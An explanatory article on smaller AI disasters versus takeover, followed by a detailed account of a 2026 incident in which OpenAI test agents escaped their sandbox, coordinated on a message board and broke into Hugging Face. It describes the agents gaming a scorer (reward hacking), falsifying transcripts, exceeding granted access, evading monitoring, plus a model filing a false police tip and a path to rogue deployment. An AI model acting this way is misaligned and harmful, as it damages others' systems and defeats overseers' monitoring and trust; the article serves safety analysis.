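# Smaller AI disasters that need only some of the abilities a takeover would need

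## Why a takeover needs many abilities and a smaller disaster needs few

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will. People who study the risk usually picture a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. They also tend to picture an agent, an AI model that uses software tools to act over many steps with little human direction. A takeover would be an existential catastrophe, a category that includes human extinction. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) cites two other examples from Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk: the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Bales adds that most people doubt AI can yet do harm on such a scale.

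A sub-existential catastrophe is a disaster with mass deaths or very large losses after which humanity survives and still controls its future. An engineered pandemic that killed twenty million people would be one, and so would a cyberattack that left a large country without electricity for a month. A common argument for worrying less about an AI takeover is that the AI would have to be good at many different things. This argument is much less reassuring about smaller disasters.

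### The weakest-link argument

An AI would need many abilities to take over the world. It would need to hack, to escape its developers' computers and to get money and machines. It would need to persuade people to work for it, or at least not to work against it. Hacking and persuasion would probably not defeat an army, so it would also need a weapon, and the usual candidate is a biological one. It would need to plan over months or years and to conceal the plan while people could still switch it off. It would also need to run physical industry. Data centres use up power, spare parts and chips, and an AI that killed or disabled the people who supply these would not last long without a replacement for them.

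Those six abilities are one example of a full set, meaning all the abilities an AI would need to take and keep control of the world against human resistance. Splitting planning in two or adding military robotics would change little. According to the weakest-link argument, an AI takeover requires every ability in the set, so the danger begins only when AI gains the last one. On this view, an AI that hacks better than any person but cannot keep a chip factory running is still some way from taking and keeping control.

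This is a good argument, and the unevenness of AI's abilities makes it stronger. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026), a short essay on AI's mix of strengths and weaknesses, uses a toy model that economists call O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a job consists of several tasks, and the result is the product of how well each one goes. How well a task goes can be read as its probability of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI succeeds at each of five stages of a takeover 95% of the time and at the sixth only 2% of the time. Its chance of completing all six is about 1.5%. Perfect performance on the first five would raise that only to 2%, so progress in what AI already does well hardly matters until the sixth stage improves.

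This reasoning holds only if every route to takeover requires the slow ability, and there may be more than one sufficient combination of abilities. For example, an AI that kept human workers at their posts by paying or threatening them might not need robots to run its factories, in which case slow progress in robotics would not delay a takeover. If there are several such combinations, the earliest date for takeover depends on which one is complete first.

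### What the dates show

The weakest-link argument puts a date on takeover. It does not put a date on every disaster, and simple arithmetic explains why. Write *t*(*a*) for the year in which some AI first has ability *a* at the level the job requires. If a takeover needs every ability in a set *S*, the earliest year in which it could happen is

*T*(*S*) = the largest *t*(*a*) among the abilities in *S*.

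A smaller disaster needs only a partial set *D*, which contains some, but not all, of the abilities in the full set *S*. The earliest year it could happen, *T*(*D*), is the largest *t*(*a*) among the abilities in *D*. Every ability in *D* is also in *S*, so a takeover isn't possible until the last ability in *D* arrives, and it may also need abilities that arrive later. The disaster therefore becomes possible no later than a takeover does, so *T*(*D*) ≤ *T*(*S*), and perhaps many years sooner. The gap, *T*(*S*) − *T*(*D*), is the time between the arrival of a partial set that can cause a given disaster and the arrival of the full set.

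Suppose a takeover needs four abilities, and AI becomes skilled enough at hacking in 2026, biology in 2027, long-range planning in 2030 and running physical industry in 2034. These dates are invented and are not forecasts, and the example uses only four abilities to keep the table short.

| What the event needs | Last of these to arrive | First possible year | Gap before takeover is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
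| Hacking | Hacking | 2026 | 8 years |
| Hacking and biology | Biology | 2027 | 7 years |
| Biology and planning | Planning | 2030 | 4 years |
| Hacking and industry | Industry | 2034 | None |
| All four (takeover) | Industry | 2034 | Not applicable |

In this imaginary world, the weakest-link argument correctly rules out an AI takeover before 2034. But anyone who concluded from it in 2027 that there was nothing to fear from AI and pathogens would be badly wrong.

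If a smaller disaster needs the ability that arrives last, as in the fourth row of the table, it becomes possible no earlier than a takeover. In other cases, the gap between the two may be short. If industry arrived in 2031 instead of 2034, a disaster that needed biology and planning would become possible only a year before a takeover. If AI systems did much of the work of AI research, several missing abilities might arrive within months of one another.

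The first year in which a disaster is possible also doesn't show when it will happen, or whether it will. A person or an AI must have a reason to act, and the defences must fail. Estimating how likely that is within the gap requires evidence about actual cases. The first possible year doesn't show how much harm the disaster would do either. An event that becomes possible in 2026 might kill nobody or kill millions. It might happen in public, or investigators might blame an ordinary criminal and never learn that an AI took part.

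### Lower levels, human helpers and dangerous weaknesses

Abilities come in degrees, although the table treats each one as something an AI either has or lacks. A smaller disaster may need less of the same skill. Shutting a hospital chain out of its patient records takes far less hacking skill than keeping the world's armed forces offline. So even a disaster that needs all six abilities in the sample set could come years before a takeover, because it needs weaker versions of them.

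How much skill an AI needs to cause a disaster depends partly on the world around it. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) points out that the skill at biological warfare needed to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. He also notes that a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with no more than ordinary human intelligence. That person is dangerous because of their position and access, and an AI with modest skills could likewise do a great deal of damage if it had the wrong permissions.

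People can also supply abilities an AI lacks. In Coey's model, if the cost of dividing up the work is low enough, each task goes to whichever of the two, human or AI, does it better. Coey is writing about economic output, but the same multiplication applies to crime. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI attempts a four-step extortion scheme. It succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first three steps (finding a flaw, breaking in, sorting the stolen files) and 10% of the time at the last, collecting the ransom without getting caught. Alone, it completes the scheme about 7% of the time. If a practised criminal who succeeds 80% of the time handles the last step instead, the figure rises to 58% without any improvement in the AI.

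Human helpers could also bring a takeover forward to some extent. Sotala lists several reasons why people might voluntarily give an AI freedom or power, including competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, and confidence that the system is safe. But a takeover, by definition, goes against humanity's will, and the helpers would be among the losers. An AI would have to deceive them or buy them off for as long as it depended on them. No one has to deceive a ransomware gang into using AI for an attack, because the gang wants the money. A dictator who used an AI to take over the world permanently would also want the result, but that would be a human takeover rather than an AI one, though it could still be an existential catastrophe of the kind Ord describes. Human help therefore probably brings smaller disasters forward more than it does an AI takeover.

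Some disasters would happen partly because the AI lacks an ability. Coey gives the example of a system that is good at explaining bioweapons but bad at judging the moral intent of the person who asks. Better judgement would make that system safer. Similarly, an agent could cause an accident if it were skilled enough to reconfigure a water plant's controls but not to notice that the plant was real and not a simulation. The date arithmetic leaves such cases out because it counts only the abilities an event needs, not the ones whose absence makes it worse. Accidents of this type would happen before AI is good at everything, and some would become rarer as AI improved.

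Coey calls an AI's worst-case performance a lagging indicator when its abilities are very uneven, because by the time the worst ability matches a human's, the average and the best will be far beyond human level. This matters for the weakest-link argument because watching the worst performance is then less cautious than it looks. Someone who waited for the slowest ability before worrying would overlook the stronger ones in the meantime.

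### Decisive and major advantages

Sotala's terms already distinguished a takeover from lesser disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, had written of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for an AI to achieve complete world domination. Sotala found this too strict a test for danger. An AI could attack civilisation, destroy most of it, and perish in the attempt. That would be a catastrophe even though the AI never had a decisive strategic advantage.

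Sotala therefore added the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead that is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. An AI with a major strategic advantage could do that much harm without any prospect of ruling afterwards, provided it had some reason to act rather than wait for a better opportunity.

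Sotala argues that an AI could gain such an advantage from what he calls crucial capabilities, abilities that are enough for major damage whatever else the system can or cannot do. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects that others exist. The publisher's abstract for the underlying book chapter, Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that these capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from "narrow AI", built for one kind of task, to full superintelligence. Sotala argues that a machine need only be superior in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for the harm in question. This is his reply to the familiar objection that intelligence has many dimensions and so no machine will be superior in all of them.

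"Disjunctive" in the title refers to the logic of "or", since any one of several routes can lead to a catastrophe. Each additional route makes it more likely that at least one is open. A takeover, under the weakest-link argument, requires hacking, persuasion, biology and other abilities together, so each additional requirement makes it harder. Sotala did not show that any particular route was open in 2018, and his threshold of ten million deaths excludes nearly every disaster in recorded history. Legislators and companies have since set their own thresholds for smaller harms.

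### How much harm counts

California set the lowest threshold in common use for an AI catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

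The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. None of these requires all the abilities a takeover would need. In the first case, California's definition assumes that a person supplies everything except the expertise.

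New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same test, but older summaries describe an earlier version. For example, a table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's threshold for "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed the final version, an amendment, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion and its three kinds of conduct. It also excludes a fall in the value of equity from property damage, so an AI-run attack that cut a company's stock-market value by $5 billion and did no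 other damage would not count as a catastrophe in New York.

OpenAI set a much higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover lesser harms. A second document that OpenAI publishes for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would therefore meet the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

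| Standard | People harmed | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California Legislature) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York State Senate) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, not counting lost equity value |
| "Severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
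| Catastrophic risk (Sotala) | Ten million or more killed | No figure |

The human toll rises by a factor of about 200,000 from the first row to the last. All four rows fall within the range of sub-existential catastrophes, so saying that AI "could cause a catastrophe" conveys very little without a number. Under the two state laws, only harm from a single incident counts toward the threshold. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million would each fall far below it, even though their combined cost would exceed it.

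Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acts before a model has all the abilities a takeover would need. The company separately measures biological and chemical skill, cybersecurity skill and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and crossing either brings new obligations regardless of how the model scores in the other areas. OpenAI says that biological skill at the Critical level could lead to millions of deaths. It also warns that a model that combines strong hacking with the ability to carry out long plans unaided could evade the monitoring OpenAI uses to track every other risk.

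An AI model has already reached one of these thresholds. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with added protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The rating measures Astra's abilities and doesn't show that it has caused harm. But it is a real example of the pattern in the invented table, because Astra reached the top of OpenAI's scale for hacking when nobody was suggesting that it could run the world's industry.

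These thresholds may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company considered the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI still applied the framework's Critical level to Astra in September.

### Questions to ask of each case

Disasters that differ this much are hard to compare unless we ask of each one which abilities the AI used, how good it had to be at them, and which of the abilities a takeover would need it lacked. If it lacked many of them, the event was far from a takeover, but we can't work out from this how many years away a takeover is.

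Who or what made up for the abilities the AI lacked? It might be a criminal with a bank account, or a company with poor security. Sometimes nothing did, because the harm did not require those abilities. How much harm followed, or could follow, and which lines in the table would it cross?

How people respond to an AI disaster depends first on attribution, which means establishing, in a way others accept, that AI was a cause. An event that would otherwise look like any other disaster may then become a warning shot, which is a harmful or nearly harmful event, short of existential, that could move people to reduce the larger risk. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but was stopped or ended harmlessly, can serve the same purpose if enough people hear about it. Both state laws require developers to report some events even if nobody was hurt. Developers must report a model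 that deceives them in order to defeat their monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the manner of the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for the report, and New York allows 72 hours.

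## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do it, and OpenAI did not realise for more than a week. The agents were very good at hacking but showed few of the other abilities a takeover would need.

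Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. OpenAI carried out one and published a technical report. It let outside researchers carry out the other, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in the agents' messages and logs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Claims about what the agents believed or wanted are based on the reasoning that the models write out as text while they work.

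### The test and the early signs

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a storage service they all shared.

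Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40% of them, the specified flaw cannot yield the flag, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on tasks like these were the most likely to look for a way to cheat.

Agents had begun to misuse Artifactory two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this.

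On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the test and to the agents' improvised message board. The on-call responders advised that the run could continue. The activity went on until 4 July, when its volume knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level compromise and closed the hole. It also rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

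### The message board

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt service and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents apart. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

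Within hours, the agents worked out how to derive the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, the logs of what each agent had done, and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of what they did next, including the break-in, was an effort to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not run.

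The agents organised themselves. About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more of its run left. The newer agent split the problem into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. The agents made rules about who could change shared files, set up mailboxes and, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, began to sign important messages cryptographically. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task to learn something useful to the others. Many of these volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose.

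### The break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online and posted them to the board. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could contain clues about the scorer. Early on 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, including credentials for the systems that run the live service. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of linked computers.

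The agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

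The attack subsided before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. The investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

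The answer came from an alert on 19 July about a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model and had regained administrator access using key material that the earlier agents had left behind. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

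Attribution therefore depended partly on luck. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation and might have identified OpenAI anyway. But the logs that confirmed the source of the attack belonged to OpenAI, which chose to share them. If the agents had been running on the machines of someone who did not want to know, Hugging Face might still be looking for human attackers.

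Nobody was hurt, and the known damage consists of stolen data, stolen credentials and the work of rebuilding systems. The agents evaded their developer's control, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in California law's definition of a catastrophic risk, but the losses were far below the law's threshold.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's account is the only source for the signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that did most of the hacking. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

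The investigators also had far too much to read. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They handed most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch them lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from searches of stored records that the investigators could cross-check, but claims about motive and teamwork are less certain.

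Both investigations describe agents that were trying to pass a test, but they differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to understand the scorer. Their AI assistants examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labeled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30. Nobody checked these labels in detail.

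The accounts also differ on tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, because the outside investigators found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them.

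### Missing abilities and missing motives

If the agents didn't use an ability, that supports the weakest-link argument only if they lacked it. If they had no reason to use it, a later group of agents might have one.

The agents lacked some of the abilities a takeover would need. As far as anyone can tell, by 13 July none had managed to erase the parts of its transcript that showed it cheating, though this was a major goal for many of them. They never found a general way past the scorer they imagined. Their teamwork sometimes broke down: one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then took their silence as consent. They also depended on OpenAI's machines, and the attack collapsed when most of the runs ended. According to the June 2026 version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of earlier cases, keeping an unauthorised deployment running against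 a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond what agents had shown they could do. The July incident did not test this, because nobody was trying to shut the agents down until the attack on Hugging Face was over.

The agents also seem to have had little motive to deceive people. When they wrote about falsifying their transcripts, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. The clearest exceptions were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files at Hugging Face. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea, so we don't know whether the email would have worked.

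One agent held a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's running machines, but it held back on ethical grounds. The agents could therefore have carried out some costly sabotage through hacking alone, but they had no use for sabotage.

The investigators did not list lasting power among the agents' motives, and some agents agreed to experiments that might end their own runs. The closest thing to a desire for power was a general interest in acquiring shared infrastructure and credentials, which the AI assistants detected in 66 of the 100 agents. That interest helped the agents cheat, but it would help just as much with a more dangerous aim.

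Planning is harder to classify. The agents kept projects going for four days and passed them on when a run was ending, which is more than most people would have expected. But a takeover might require months or years of planning, and the agents' runs were too short to show whether they could have managed that. The incident provides no evidence about biological weapons or physical industry, since the agents needed neither.

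People unintentionally supplied what the agents still lacked. OpenAI provided the computers, the days of running time and the impossible tasks, and it had removed the filters. Strangers had left their credentials online. The agents showed little interest in hiding from humans, and they didn't need to be good at it because OpenAI was slow to respond. They went unnoticed for more than a week, and in June staff had seen part of what was happening and let it continue. OpenAI says it has since installed monitoring of agents' written reasoning that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitoring would work only while agents keep writing down what they are doing.

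### How close was it to a takeover?

Cotra published a personal assessment in the same week as the investigation. She compared the break-in with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a typical case was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. She wrote that July felt more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover, in terms of the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and duration of their projects, and their deceptiveness. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents keep running inside a company without its permission.

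On 30 August, Cotra added an explanation for readers who had asked how a takeover could be so near when it seemed to require superhuman weapons or persuasion, or an army of robots. She expects agents to be capable of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, but any takeover would come later. The hidden agents would weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models, and gradually gain control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the same systems, which would put military power within the agents' reach.

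This is a serious reply to the weakest-link argument, because agents would no longer need some of the abilities if people went on building the chips and running the power stations without knowing whom they were working for. But the route requires agents to deceive people for a long time, which the July agents barely tried to do. "Halfway" is also an impression of how far the agents' behaviour had changed, and it doesn't show that the second half would be as easy as the first.

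Cotra also suspects that the July break-in may have been the last clear warning, because future agents could cover their tracks better and a company could play down what it found. The last part of her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get". These agents were hardly hiding from people, yet OpenAI discovered them only because of an alert about another attack, which gives her worry some support.

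In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) was most alarmed by the coordination. He fears that AI systems both cooperate better than humans and move much faster. The speed is well documented, but Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI assistants may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was.

OpenAI takes a milder view, agreeing that the agents were misaligned but attributing the break-in to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that led them off course. On this view, the break-in was an extreme case of reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten likewise calls it a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. The lack of safeguards also contributed. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found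 that the instructions and software used in its customers' versions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

Those experiments are good evidence that the same models would behave much better in ordinary products. They are less reassuring about research, where companies deliberately remove safeguards to see what a model can do. OpenAI also found that the cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the main model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent broke into the place where the correct answer was stored, copied the answer and received a positive reward.

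According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour in August. In some of its runs, agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so impossible tasks do not explain all such behaviour. The article adds that agents can cause damage without an agenda of their own.

That last point matters more for smaller disasters than the argument between Cotra and OpenAI does. If the agents were only pursuing a test score, a takeover is further off than Cotra fears, because they would first have to start seeking power. But people whose servers an agent might break into to get its score are not much safer. If the agents had believed that a hospital's network held the scorer's code, they might well have broken into that network instead.

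### Similar incidents elsewhere

Before the break-in, METR had counted 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It collected most of them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence.

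The 44 cases are useful as a record of how severe agents' misbehavior was before July, and nothing in METR's account of them resembles a thousand agents working together. They don't measure how often agents misbehave, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and it could not count cases that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

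Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had done much the same. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the incident as an autonomous attack that compromised a real target.

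The Meta and Anthropic cases required less skill than OpenAI's because human error had left the way to the internet open, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out. The News reported that Irregular, the firm that ran Meta's test, called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and said that no model had escaped from a sandbox. Anthropic later searched its recent internal tests for escapes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach outside systems, although models had exploited several faulty set-ups.

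Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October, some from everyday use inside the company rather than from tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used a web form to tell a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). This false tip required no hacking skill. Anthropic judged the effects of the incidents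 minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

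## What governments and companies did after the break-in

By early December 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face had led OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Several states had opened inquiries into the company, and California had sued it, but Congress had passed no law in response. The agents had used only some of the abilities a takeover would need and had hurt nobody, so the response since July is a fair test of whether such an incident can work as a warning.

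Many people called the break-in a warning shot. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it a warning shot "to not make them smarter". In September, the sponsors of three state AI laws used the same phrase in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

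Hugging Face had contained the attack with the help of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia and its partners in a new industry alliance cited this as evidence that defenders need open tools. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that OpenAI's stories about dangerous models also persuade investors that the models are powerful.

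### Steps that began earlier

Some measures that look like responses to the break-in were already under way before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that created a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order also led to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, which the White House announced on 14 July. The governor of Illinois signed a frontier AI safety law on 6 July. In June, OpenAI called for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

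The best-known bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is less clearly a response to the break-in. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the break-in as a reason for it. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out, and Hugging Face did not announce the intrusion until 16 July. The break-in therefore can't have given the sponsors the idea, though it probably won the bill more attention.

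### Changes inside the companies

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then approved the remaining work case by case. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

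The most specific change was to monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Now, whenever a model uses tools in training or testing, detectors inspect its internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June the default was the opposite, and responders let the run continue after an alert, so OpenAI seems to have learned from that mistake. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

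The break-in's role in the slowdown is less clear. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and the evidence of Astra's hacking skill. Astra had played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI's framework already required extra safeguards for a model at the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Yet chief executive Sam Altman had said in July that the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both statements could be true if the break-in stopped the work in July and Astra's abilities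 kept some of it stopped in August. Either way, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first saying it could not rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI disclosed more about the incident than it had to. Its staff described the agents' message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and three weeks later the company published a 37-page report alongside the outside investigation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. This makes it harder for other companies to judge whether their own tests could lead to a similar incident.

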